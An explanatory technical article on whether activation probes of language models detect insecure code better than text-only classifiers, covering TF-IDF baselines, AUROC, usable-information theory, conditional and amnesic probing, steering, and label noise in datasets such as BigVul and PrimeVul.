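# Text-only classifiers on source code as baselines for activation probes of insecurity

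## What is compared when a probe is set against a classifier of the code text?

An activation probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict a label from the internal states of a language model. Language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text, and many now read and write code. To test whether such a model represents security, researchers run it on functions with and without a known flaw, record its internal states, and check whether a probe can tell the two groups apart.

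The probe is compared with a text-only baseline, a second classifier that learns from the same examples and labels but receives only the code as written. This comparison is needed because a good probe score does not by itself show that the model represents insecurity. The model's internal states also carry simple facts about the text, such as its length and which words occur in it, and those facts may correlate with the label in a given collection of code.

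### Vulnerable code and its fix

Code is vulnerable when someone who controls part of its input can make it do something its author never meant to allow, such as revealing other users' records or overwriting memory. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is the standard list of types of software flaw. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, distinguishes a CWE, which is a type of flaw such as SQL injection (CWE-089), from an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which is a single disclosed vulnerability.

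SQL injection fits in a short Python function that looks up a user in a database:

```python
def find_user(cur, name):
    cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '%s'" % name)
    return cur.fetchone()
```

The `%` operator pastes the name into the query as raw text. A visitor who enters `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early, and the query then matches every user in the table. The usual repair is a parameterised query, in which the database driver receives the command and the name separately:

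```python
def find_user(cur, name):
    cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = %s", (name,))
    return cur.fetchone()
```

The flawed line has single quotes around `%s` and a free-standing `%`. The repaired line has commas and an extra pair of brackets instead. Both lines have the same number of characters, so length does not distinguish them.

A C function that copies a name into a record behaves differently:

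```c
void set_name(struct user *u, const char *src, size_t n) {
    memcpy(u->name, src, n);
}
```

The field `u->name` has a fixed size. If `n` comes from a stranger's network packet and exceeds that size, the copy runs on into whatever memory lies behind the field, an out-of-bounds write (CWE-787). The fix is a bounds check:

```c
void set_name(struct user *u, const char *src, size_t n) {
    if (n > sizeof(u->name))
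        return;
    memcpy(u->name, src, n);
}
```

Every token of the flawed version also occurs in the repaired one, so only the absence of `if`, `>`, `sizeof` and `return` marks the flaw. The fix also lengthens the function from 29 names and symbols to 42, so a classifier that used only length could label this pair correctly.

Researchers collect such vulnerable-fixed pairs from commits, the recorded changes in which programmers repaired a flaw. The function before the commit gets the label "vulnerable" and the function after it the label "secure". Two collections come up again and again in this field:

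- SVEN, by He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, holds 803 hand-checked pairs in Python and C/C++ from GitHub security fixes, across nine CWEs.
- PrimeVul, by Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, holds 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign C/C++ functions across 140 CWEs, with 5,480 pairs whose two versions share at least 80% of their text.

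The two versions in a pair come from the same project and do the same job, so a classifier cannot separate them by noticing that, for example, network code has more flaws than date formatting. He and Vechev observe that only the edited code determines whether the function is secure. But the edit itself has surface cues, such as length. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, drew 1,000 C/C++ pairs from a larger pool for their probe experiments, and the repaired version was longer in 87.5% of them. Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, found that the vulnerable code was 20% longer on average in another set of C pairs. A few very long functions can skew an average, so the two figures do not necessarily conflict, but they suggest that which version tends to be longer depends on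 the dataset.

### Building the probe

The first step is to run the language model over the function. The model splits the code into tokens (words, parts of words, symbols) and turns each into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. Each layer then updates every vector, and these intermediate vectors are called activations, or hidden states. In models that generate code from left to right, the state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The state at the closing brace of `set_name` can therefore reflect the whole function, while the state at the opening `void` cannot reflect whether a bounds check comes later.

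The next step is to choose a layer and pool its states, one per token, into a single vector for the function. Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's state; *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) built its probes this way on SVEN pairs. Mean pooling averages the states over all tokens, and max pooling takes the largest value of each coordinate across all tokens.

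In the experiments of Melo and colleagues, the pooling method alone changed the score by 0.117, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SVEN's SQL injection functions average 18 lines and its out-of-bounds write functions average 199. A two-line check contributes very little to an average over 199 lines. Max pooling can preserve a strong local response, but it discards how often the response occurred.

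Last comes the classifier itself, normally a logistic regression. With mean pooling over $T$ tokens at layer $\ell$, the whole probe is

$$a = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} h_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a + b)}}$$

where $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the state at token $i$, $a$ the pooled vector, and $p$ the probe's estimate that the function is vulnerable. Training adjusts only the weights $w$ (one per coordinate) and the constant $b$, until $p$ is high for the vulnerable examples and low for the secure ones. The language model itself stays as it was. A penalty on large weights usually keeps the probe from fitting accidents of the training data, a real danger when the data are few: Yu and colleagues had some 50 to 150 examples for each type of flaw.

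Researchers don't know in advance which layer will work best, so they fit a probe at many layers and keep the best one. Wiryadi searched over layers, pooling methods and penalty strengths together, and for all five models the selected probe used max pooling or a variant that slides a window along the code.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes as a way to study what the individual layers of a network contribute. The reason to keep the probe linear is that a more powerful classifier might compute the answer itself from scattered cues, and its success would then reveal little about how the model organises the information. Even a linear probe can memorise to some extent, so the probing literature also uses control tasks with random labels.

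### Building the text baseline

The simplest text-only baseline follows the same steps without the language model. Cut the code into tokens, count how often each one occurs, and forget the order. This is a bag-of-tokens. Raw counts give too much weight to tokens that occur everywhere, so the usual practice is to weight them by TF-IDF, term frequency times inverse document frequency:

$$\text{tfidf}(t,d) = \text{tf}(t,d)\cdot \ln\frac{N}{\text{df}(t)}$$

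Here $\text{tf}(t,d)$ is the number of times token $t$ occurs in function $d$, $N$ is the number of functions in the collection, and $\text{df}(t)$ is the number of functions that contain $t$ at all. (Software packages add small smoothing terms.)

If the four functions above are the whole collection, then $N=4$. An opening bracket occurs in all of them and gets the weight $\ln(4/4)=0$, however often it appears. `return` occurs in three of them and gets $\ln(4/3)\approx 0.29$. `sizeof` occurs once, in the repaired C function, and gets $\ln 4\approx 1.39$. The single quote occurs twice in the flawed SQL function and nowhere else, so its weight there is $2\ln 4\approx 2.77$.

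Each function is now a vector with one coordinate per token in the vocabulary, and the same logistic regression takes this vector as input. From these four examples it would learn a positive weight for the single quote, which pushes the score towards "vulnerable", and negative weights for `if` and `sizeof`. Because the probe and the text baseline use the same kind of classifier, a difference in their performance comes from their inputs rather than from the classifier's capacity.

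Cichoń and Dmitruk make roughly this comparison. Their probe is a logistic regression on mean-pooled states. Their baseline uses TF-IDF with 50,000 features over names and symbols, and damps repeated tokens so that a tenth occurrence adds less than the first. Both use the same data split.

A bag-of-tokens classifier cannot detect flaws that depend only on the order of the tokens. Moving the bounds check in `set_name` below the call to `memcpy` makes the function vulnerable again, because the check then comes too late, but it leaves the bag of tokens unchanged. The activations do change, because each one depends on the tokens before it.

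### Scoring the two classifiers

Both classifiers give each function a score between 0 and 1. Suppose that one of them produced these (invented) scores on three pairs, two of them from the same program:

| Pair | Project | Vulnerable version | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL query | web shop | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Bounds check A | packet parser | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Bounds check B | packet parser | 0.30 | 0.20 |

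Within-pair ranking is the share of pairs in which the vulnerable version scores higher than its fix. Here it does so in all three pairs, which gives 1.0, compared with 0.5 expected by chance.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable example scores above a randomly chosen secure one, whichever pair each comes from. Chance is again 0.5. The table has nine such combinations. The vulnerable score of 0.90 is above all three secure scores, 0.60 is above two and 0.30 is above one, so the AUROC is 6/9, or about 0.67. If more pairs followed the same pattern, the AUROC for $n$ pairs would be $(n+1)/2n$, which falls towards chance as $n$ grows even though within-pair ranking stays perfect.

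Real code gives a similar result. Melo and colleagues found a direction in the activations that orders 87 to 88% of pairs correctly, but their probes' AUROC peaks at about 0.65. They warn against reading the first number as a detection rate. A tool that scans a program has to classify each function by a threshold, without a repaired version for comparison. In the table, no threshold separates vulnerable from repaired code, because the repaired SQL query scores higher than both vulnerable C functions. Code review is the exception, because a proposed change includes both the old and new versions.

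Either measure is useful only on code that the classifier did not train on, and randomly splitting code into training and test sets is not enough. Ding and colleagues found that random splits had put functions from the same commit in both sets. One such commit repaired the same flaw in several functions in the same way. Some repairs also use names that exist in only one project. He and Vechev give the example of `ND_TCHECK_16BITS`, a check in the network tool tcpdump.

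Suppose both repairs in the packet parser use a check of that kind. If pair B is in the training data when the classifier scores pair A, the classifier has learned to associate this name with secure code, and its score for the fixed version of A might drop from 0.50 to 0.10. The AUROC would then rise from 6/9 to 7/9, about 0.78, because of a word that will never appear in another program. A grouped split prevents this by keeping all examples from one project, pair or prompt together in either the training data or the test data.

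Splitting a pair between the training and test sets causes a different problem, because a classifier that has memorised the vulnerable version will tend to label its near-identical fix as vulnerable too. In Melo and colleagues' experiments, whether pairs stayed together changed AUROC by 0.055 with last-token pooling and 0.016 with mean pooling. The probe and the baseline need the same split, since otherwise the gap between their scores may come from the difference in splits.

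### What the probe's score leaves open

Even with grouped splits and fresh test data, the probe could rank the C pair correctly for different reasons. The model may represent the fact that `n` can exceed the size of the field, or the probe may only be detecting the tokens `if` and `sizeof`. The states at those tokens differ from the states at other tokens whatever the model represents about memory, some of that difference remains after pooling, and logistic regression can learn weights that pick it up. The TF-IDF classifier also ranks the pair correctly by detecting those tokens.

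Code length can confound the comparison in the same way. *LPASS* (Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of lines in a piece of code as an example of what a probe on hidden states may predict. A probe trained to predict "vulnerable" can also use length wherever it correlates with the label. The probe and the text classifier may then score well for the same reason, and the probe's score alone does not show whether the model represents the flaw or only the words and length that correlate with it.

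## If insecurity can be read from the code, what would beating a text classifier show?

A language model computes its activations from the text it receives, so they contain no evidence about a flaw beyond what is in the text. Someone who could analyse code perfectly would gain nothing from them. A probe could still score higher than a text classifier, because real classifiers are limited and may struggle to extract a label that follows from the text. Much of the theory of probing concerns this gap between the information present and the information a given classifier can use.

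### Activations hold no more information than the text

Entropy, written $H(Y)$, measures the uncertainty about a label $Y$. If half the functions in a collection are vulnerable, the label's entropy is one bit. Let $X$ be the text of a function, and $H(Y\mid X)$ the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the text. The mutual information between text and label is $I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$.

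The same model produces the same activations whenever it processes the same text, so the activations are a function of the text, $A=\phi(X)$. The data-processing inequality then gives

$$I(\phi(X);Y)\le I(X;Y).$$

Anyone who has the text can run the model to get the activations, so knowing both leaves the same uncertainty about $Y$ as knowing the text alone, $H(Y\mid X,A)=H(Y\mid X)$. Discarding the text cannot reduce that uncertainty, so $H(Y\mid A)\ge H(Y\mid X,A)$. The uncertainty given the activations is therefore at least as large as the uncertainty given the text, $H(Y\mid A)\ge H(Y\mid X)$.

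Here $X$ has to include everything the model received. If a prompt came before the code, the states at the code tokens may carry information from the prompt that a classifier given only the code lacks.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made a stronger argument about BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector that depends on the other words. Two different sentences practically never produce the same vectors, so in principle one could recover a sentence from its vectors. The vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. For code, pooling the states into one vector can lose information but cannot add any.

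A bag-of-tokens $b(X)$ does discard something, namely the order of the tokens, so activations could hold more information than the bag. But if the activations preserve the text and both classifiers are perfect, the gain over the bag is

$$I(\phi(X);Y)-I(b(X);Y)=I(X;Y\mid b(X)).$$

The right-hand side does not contain the model, $\phi$. It measures only how much the order of tokens matters to vulnerability, which is a fact about code and would be the same for every model whose activations preserve the text. Pimentel and colleagues reach the same result for grammar, where researchers would learn about the language from perfect probes but nothing about the representation.

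Pimentel and colleagues trained neural networks to predict parts of speech in eleven languages from BERT's vectors, and compared the results with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. BERT did better in only five of the languages. The true gain from BERT cannot be negative, but the estimate for Turkish was −0.13 bits because the probes could not extract everything from BERT's vectors with the training data they had. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that probing research should study how easily information can be extracted instead of how much there is, but they leave open how to define ease.

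### Information that a limited classifier can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives one possible definition of usable information. Its motivating example is an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt the message, so it has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text has. But any practical classifier can predict the topic only from the plain text. Decryption therefore creates usable information without adding mutual information.

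To make this precise, Xu and colleagues fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted classifiers, for example all logistic regressions. Write $f[x](y)$ for the probability that classifier $f$ assigns to label $y$ when its input is $x$. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average log loss that any classifier in the family can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

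The $\mathcal{V}$-information from $X$ to $Y$ is the reduction in that loss compared with having no input at all, written $\varnothing$:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

Classifiers in $\mathcal V$ are always allowed to ignore their input, so this quantity is never negative. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, the quantity equals mutual information and the data-processing inequality holds. If $\mathcal V$ is restricted, the inequality can fail, and applying a function $\phi$ to $X$ can make $I_{\mathcal V}(\phi(X)\to Y)$ larger than $I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)$.

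For example, moving the bounds check in `set_name` below the call to `memcpy` brings back the flaw but leaves the token counts unchanged, so no logistic regression on those counts can separate the two versions. Suppose one coordinate of the language model's state at the closing brace is high whenever a copy comes before its check. A logistic regression on that state can then separate the two versions with a single weight. A programmer could have worked out the same thing from the text, but here the language model has already computed it.

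If a probe beats a word-count baseline that uses the same kind of classifier, that is evidence that the model has made the label easier to extract. This does not contradict the data-processing inequality, which ignores how hard information is to extract.

The result depends on the family of classifiers used, so researchers have to justify measuring what a logistic regression can use. A common justification is that the model's later layers also begin by applying linear maps to the states, so they can extract whatever a linear probe can. In at least one case, a slightly richer family made almost no difference. Melo and colleagues replaced their linear probe with a small neural network of 64 hidden units, and its best AUROC was 0.635 to 0.644 across their models, compared with 0.648 for the linear probe.

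$\mathcal{V}$-information also doesn't measure how many examples a classifier needs to come close to the lowest loss. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) accounts for this by counting the bits needed to send the labels to a receiver who has only the representations. The message is shorter when the labels are easier to learn from the representations. The difference matters for vulnerability data, because researchers may have only a hundred examples of a flaw. A probe could be far ahead of a text classifier after a hundred examples, even if the two tie after ten thousand.

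### What activations add to word counts

The usual comparison subtracts the baseline's score from the probe's, giving $\text{Perf}(\phi(X))-\text{Perf}(B)$, where $\phi(X)$ is the representation being probed, $B$ is the baseline's features, and $\text{Perf}$ is performance on test data. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that this difference can hide what a representation contributes. For example, a representation might encode a word's part of speech only in the rare cases where the word itself doesn't determine it. A probe on that representation would score lower than a baseline that uses only the word, even though the representation contains the information the baseline lacks.

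They propose to give the baseline's features to both classifiers:

$$\text{Perf}([B;\phi(X)])-\text{Perf}([B;\mathbf 0])$$

The brackets mean that one vector follows the other, and the zeros take the place of the activations. If performance is the negative log loss, this difference estimates the conditional $\mathcal V$-information,

$$I_{\mathcal V}(\phi(X)\to Y\mid B)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,\phi(X)).$$

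An invented example shows how the two comparisons can give different results. It has 100 C functions that copy data, 50 of them vulnerable. Of the secure functions, 40 contain a bounds check and 10 are safe without one because their callers limit the length. Of the vulnerable functions, 40 have no check and 10 have one that comes after the copy. Suppose the only useful information in the word counts is whether a check occurs. A classifier that labels every function without a check as vulnerable gets 80 of the 100 right.

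Now suppose that the activations of a model, M1, hold a blurred copy of that same fact. In nine functions out of ten they correctly signal whether a check occurs, and their errors have nothing to do with the label:

| Check in the text | M1's activations signal a check | Vulnerable | Secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 9 | 36 |
| yes | no | 1 | 4 |
| no | yes | 4 | 1 |
| no | no | 36 | 9 |

A probe on these activations classifies 74 functions correctly, more than the 50 expected by chance. But among functions with a check in the text, 20% are vulnerable whether the activations signal a check (9 of 45) or not (1 of 5). Among functions without a check, 80% are vulnerable in both cases. The activations never change the prediction of a classifier that already has the word counts, so the conditional gain is zero.

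The activations of another model, M2, hold a single different fact: whether a copy comes before its check. This signal is on for the 10 vulnerable functions with a late check and off for all the others. A probe on it gets only 60 functions right. Together with the word counts, though, it corrects every one of those 10 cases:

| Input to the classifier | Correct out of 100 | Usable information (bits) |
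|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 80 | 0.28 |
| M1's activations | 74 | 0.17 |
| Word counts and M1's activations | 80 | 0.28 |
| M2's activations | 60 | 0.11 |
| Word counts and M2's activations | 90 | 0.64 |

Ranked by probe score, M1 comes out ahead, although only M2 has computed something that the word counts miss.

$\mathcal V$-information can also be measured for single functions. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes this pointwise version, which is negative when the classifier gives the correct label a lower probability with the input than without it. For a vulnerable function with a late check, the word-count classifier assigns "vulnerable" a probability of 0.2, compared with 0.5 without any input, so the pointwise value is $\log_2(0.2/0.5)\approx-1.32$ bits. Such functions are good cases for testing whether the activations add information.

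A clear win does settle the matter. Adding word counts to a classifier that already has the activations cannot raise the lowest loss within its reach, so

$$I_{\mathcal V}(\phi(X)\to Y\mid B)\ \ge\ H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\phi(X)).$$

The right-hand side is how much lower the probe's log loss is than the text classifier's. If the probe wins, the activations add at least that much to the text. If it ties or loses, they may add a little, a lot or nothing, and finding out requires measuring the combined classifier's performance. This holds for the best classifiers in the family. With limited data, the combined classifier may overfit, so measuring the gain takes some care.

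Hewitt and colleagues found that conditioning can change how a model's layers compare. In ELMo, an older language model, the plain comparison gave the first contextual layer an advantage of 0.20 bits over fixed word vectors in predicting part of speech, and the second layer an advantage of 0.16 bits. When both classifiers received the word vectors, the advantages were 0.22 and 0.20 bits. About half of the apparent decline therefore came from information that the fixed word vectors already held. The same could happen with code. A researcher who picks the layer with the highest raw probe score may be picking the one where surface cues are easiest to extract.

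### Three claims that a probe could support

People who report a good vulnerability probe may have any of three claims in mind:

1. The label is decodable from the activations.
2. The model computes something about security beyond surface cues.
3. The model uses that information when it writes code.

The first claim, that the label can be decoded from the activations, needs no text baseline. It holds if the probe scores reliably above chance on code it did not train on, whether or not the probe beats a text classifier. A score near chance is evidence only against that particular combination of layer, pooling method and probe. The claim is also weak, because it can hold even for an untrained network. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, gave the language model GPT-2 random weights and trained a logistic regression to predict parts of speech from its states. The regression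 reached 38.8% accuracy, compared with 12.6% for always guessing the most common tag. The random network had learned nothing about grammar, but its states still differed from word to word.

The strength of the baseline matters for the second claim. Word counts are a weak baseline, and a fine-tuned code encoder is a strong one. A code encoder is a neural network pretrained on source code, such as CodeBERT, and fine-tuning trains its own weights further on the labelled functions.

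| Result for the probe | Against word counts | Against a fine-tuned code encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Win | The activations add something that the counts lack, which may or may not concern security | The best support a comparison can give, provided the encoder had enough training data |
| Tie | Words alone may explain the score; no support for the claim | The label is easy to extract, but both classifiers may rely on the same cues |
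| Loss | Evidence against a general, easily extracted representation of the flaw | Very little evidence either way |

A probe could beat word counts without detecting insecurity. Besides token order, word counts omit indentation, common phrases and the habits of particular programmers, any of which may correlate with the label. Cichoń and Dmitruk's probe beat TF-IDF on pairs of equal length, but they report that its signal tracks code that a patch adds. The probe might therefore be recognising a repair or merely an addition.

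The encoder can learn many of those cues from the same examples, because it processes the tokens in order. If a linear probe on fixed activations still outperforms it, those cues are less likely to explain the result. But fine-tuning on a hundred functions may fail, in which case the probe has only beaten a badly trained baseline. The probed model may also be much larger than the encoder, and its training data may have included the original repository and the fix.

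If a probe only ties with word counts, the model may still represent the flaw. The two classifiers may be right about different functions, as with M2, and only the combined classifier would reveal this. The probe may also be trained on the wrong task. Melo and colleagues found a direction in the activations that orders pairs well but classifies single functions poorly. They limit their conclusion to linear probes with standard pooling and do not say that absolute classification is impossible.

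A probe may also fail to beat a text classifier because the words in the dataset already predict the label well, leaving few cases where the probe could do better even if the model represents the underlying property. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests activation probes as detectors of risk outside code security. Text classifiers trained on matched pairs reached an AUROC between 0.865 and 0.955 across four sets of pairs. On one of those sets, activation probes scored slightly lower than text classifiers for all three models, with confidence intervals for the difference that included zero.

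It is more informative when a probe loses to a word-count classifier. Both are logistic regressions, and word counts take only counting to produce. If the model had a general, linear representation of the flaw, a probe should do at least as well as a few words that happen to correlate with it. But losing doesn't rule out a narrow representation, such as M2's, or one that pooling has obscured. Averaging can also blur the rare names that a TF-IDF classifier with tens of thousands of features relies on.

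Losing to a fine-tuned encoder is much less informative, because the two classifiers come from different families. The probe fits one weight per coordinate of fixed activations, while the encoder adjusts millions of weights and can build new features for the task, including features that work only on this dataset. The encoder's higher score shows that the text contains more information about insecurity than a linear probe can extract from the activations, which the data-processing inequality already allowed. The probed model may still have computed a good deal about security.

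### Why use needs an intervention

No result in the table supports the third claim. Two language models could be identical up to the probed layer but differ in later layers, so that one uses the security signal and the other ignores it. Any probe at that layer would score the same on both models, as would any text baseline, because the inputs are the same. Comparing those scores therefore cannot show whether a model uses the signal.

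Models can carry information that their task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences with 78 to 83% accuracy, about as well as from networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, it fell to between 61 and 63%, still above the 50% expected by chance.

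To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change its activations and observe the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this by removing information about a property from BERT's states. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated the process on what was left until no classifier did better than guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered states. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

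Before the intervention, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, an easy task because the words were visible in its input. Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered this to 62%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 90%. A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the most common answer, but removing that information barely changed word prediction, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with the effect of removing the property.

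These results are limited because the method removes only what a linear classifier can find, and it may also remove correlated properties. A property that no longer matters in the last layer may have mattered in earlier ones. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words from BERT, removing information about phrase boundaries from its middle layers did reduce accuracy.

Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, made a similar comparison for security, using Python code written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They labeled the code with CodeQL, a program that searches source code for known kinds of flaw. Probes on whole layers separated safe from vulnerable code with 71 to 87% accuracy, depending on the type of flaw. Yan and Yao then switched off one attention head at a time (heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) and measured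 how much the model's preference for safe over vulnerable code changed.

A head's probe accuracy barely predicted its causal effect. The rank correlation between the two never exceeded 0.072 in absolute value, and the head with the largest effect ranked between 65th and 250th by probe accuracy. Yan and Yao tested only the 256 heads with the best probe scores for each flaw, which narrows the range and may weaken the correlation. But their steering experiments support this finding. They added a vector pointing from vulnerable towards safe code to selected heads while the model was writing. Choosing heads by probe accuracy reduced the vulnerability rate by 14.6 points less, on average, than choosing them by causal effect.

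A gap between activations and output also appears when models judge code instead of writing it. Wiryadi tested a probe on 147 pairs of functions, each a vulnerable function and its fix, with types of flaw absent from the probe's training data. The probe scored the vulnerable function higher in 61 to 67% of pairs, depending on the model. When asked directly for a verdict on each function, the same models gave both functions the same verdict in 72 to 97% of pairs. The signal in the activations seldom reached the written answer, though it might still influence the code a model writes.

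Steering can show that a model's output responds to a direction. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), adding a "code security" vector in the middle layers made a model choose the secure of two completions more often, and subtracting it made the model choose the insecure one more often. Subtracting it had the larger effect. But a model may respond to steering along a direction that plays little part in its ordinary writing. Removing the direction, with a control for random damage, tests more directly whether the model relies on it.

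## How well do classifiers do that see only the code text?

Software engineers trained classifiers to find vulnerable code long before anyone probed a language model for signs of it. Any of these classifiers could serve as a text-only baseline, and their published scores show how well the text alone predicts the label in common datasets.

*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveys 81 papers from leading software engineering and security venues on classifiers that detect vulnerable code. In 88% of them, the classifier judges a single function without the rest of the program. The two most popular datasets, Devign and BigVul, each appear in 36 of the papers. Like the newer DiverseVul, they contain C and C++ functions from open-source projects and label a function as vulnerable if a security commit changed it.

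That rule produces many wrong labels. If a programmer repairs a function by giving it an extra parameter for the buffer size, every function that calls it has to change too, and all the callers get the label "vulnerable". Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul from several older collections to reduce this problem. They applied stricter labelling rules, removed duplicates, and trained on older commits and tested on newer ones. They also give these figures for label errors and for test functions that are exact copies of training functions:

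| Dataset | Functions labelled vulnerable | Correct "vulnerable" labels | Vulnerable test functions copied from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 47.9% | 24% | 0.6% |
| BigVul | 4.5% | 25% | 12.7% |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 60% | 3.3% |
| PrimeVul | 3.0% | 86–92% | 0% |

Risse and colleagues checked by hand 100 functions labeled vulnerable in each dataset and found somewhat more correct labels, at 47% in Devign, 39% in BigVul and 65% in DiverseVul.

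Most of this work reports the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged functions that carry the label "vulnerable") and recall $R$ (the share of functions with that label that the classifier flags):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If only 39% of the functions BigVul labels "vulnerable" have a flaw, a perfect flaw detector would have a recall of 0.39 on that dataset and an F1 of at most about 0.56. The best published detector has an F1 of 0.96, so it must be predicting, at least in part, which functions a security commit touched.

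### Word counts and short token sequences

VulDeePecker is a neural network that processes short snippets of C code token by token. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) compared it with a linear support vector machine, which, like logistic regression, gives each feature a single weight. The features were 3-grams, runs of three neighbouring tokens, so the simpler classifier had information about token order only within each run. The dataset holds 39,757 snippets that handle buffers. Some come from real software and others from SARD, a public collection of test programs, many of them synthetic. About 26% of the snippets are labelled vulnerable.

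On unseen snippets, the support vector machine reached an AUROC of 0.986 and VulDeePecker 0.984. They differed much more at the low false-alarm rates that a practical tool needs. With thresholds at which each wrongly flagged 2.9% of secure snippets, the support vector machine found 96.3% of the vulnerable ones and VulDeePecker found 81.8%.

Arp and colleagues also found surface cues in the data. The buffer size 32 occurs 116 times, 115 of them in secure snippets, and the size 1,024 occurs 100 times, 96 of them in secure snippets. A buffer of 32 bytes is no safer than one of 100, so these numbers predict the label only because of how the dataset was made. VulDeePecker may not have used them, because its preprocessing replaces numbers with placeholders such as `INT1`. Still, an analysis of its predictions found that these placeholders had a lot of weight, as did brackets and commas, which occur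 in nearly all code. The preprocessing also cuts each snippet to 50 tokens, which can make it impossible to tell whether the data fit the buffer.

An activation probe with an AUROC of 0.98 on these snippets would be no evidence that a language model represents buffer overflows, because a text-only classifier using three-token sequences does just as well.

Text baselines can also gain an unfair advantage when information about the test functions leaks into training. Arp and colleagues observed that researchers often cause this leak by computing TF-IDF weights over the whole dataset before they split it. The weights should come from the training data alone.

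Risse and colleagues trained a gradient boosting classifier on word counts only, discarding token order. Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones, so it can use combinations of words that a linear classifier would miss. They tested the classifier on the evaluation part of each dataset, and the whole process took 30 minutes on a laptop.

The F1 scores of text-only classifiers are easier to judge when compared with the score of a classifier that flags every function. That classifier has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share $\pi$ of vulnerable functions, so its F1 is $2\pi/(1+\pi)$.

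| Dataset | Best published detector (F1) | Word counts (F1) | Flagging every function (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

On BigVul, a classifier that uses word counts scores within 0.10 of the best detector. Exact copies may help it, since a copied function has the same counts as the original. But copies make up only about an eighth of the vulnerable test functions, so the vocabulary must predict the label in other ways too.

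The near-tie in F1 on Devign is not very meaningful, because flagging every function gives about the same score. Accuracy is more informative there. A classifier using word counts reached 63.2% and the best detector 67.6%, compared with about 52% for always answering "secure", so both had learned something, but not much.

On DiverseVul, a classifier using word counts did barely better than flagging everything. Risse and colleagues take this as a sign, but not proof, that the dataset may contain fewer surface cues. Their experiment shows that a classifier can score well on the other two datasets without detecting flaws, but they say they have not proved that published detectors do so.

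Their manual review makes it plausible, though. Two security researchers examined the 300 sampled functions and judged 151 to be truly vulnerable. In all 151 cases, they needed code from outside the function to tell. For 82 of 90 functions labeled "secure", they could also construct a surrounding program in which the function would be vulnerable. Whether the unchecked `set_name` is vulnerable likewise depends on the surrounding code, because it is harmless if every caller limits `n`.

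When a flaw depends on a function's callers, that limits how accurate any classifier of isolated functions can be. An activation probe that gets the function without its callers faces the same limit. Correct predictions can still rest on legitimate evidence, since a missing check makes a flaw more likely even when the callers determine whether there is one.

### Code metrics

Code metrics discard even the words in the code. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (Weissberg, Pirch et al., 2025) computes 23 metrics for each function in PrimeVul, including the numbers of local variables, loops, return statements and pointer operations, the nesting depth, and the size of the syntax tree. An automated search then built a classifier from standard methods within ten minutes.

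Weissberg and colleagues compared it with five language models that they fine-tuned on the same data. UniXcoder, PDBERT and LineVul are encoders with 125 million parameters each. CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2 are code generators with about 7 billion. Besides F1, they report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), for which chance is roughly the share of vulnerable functions. The scores are averages over ten runs:

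| Classifier | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| 23 code metrics | 0.203 | 0.138 |
| UniXcoder | 0.207 | 0.133 |
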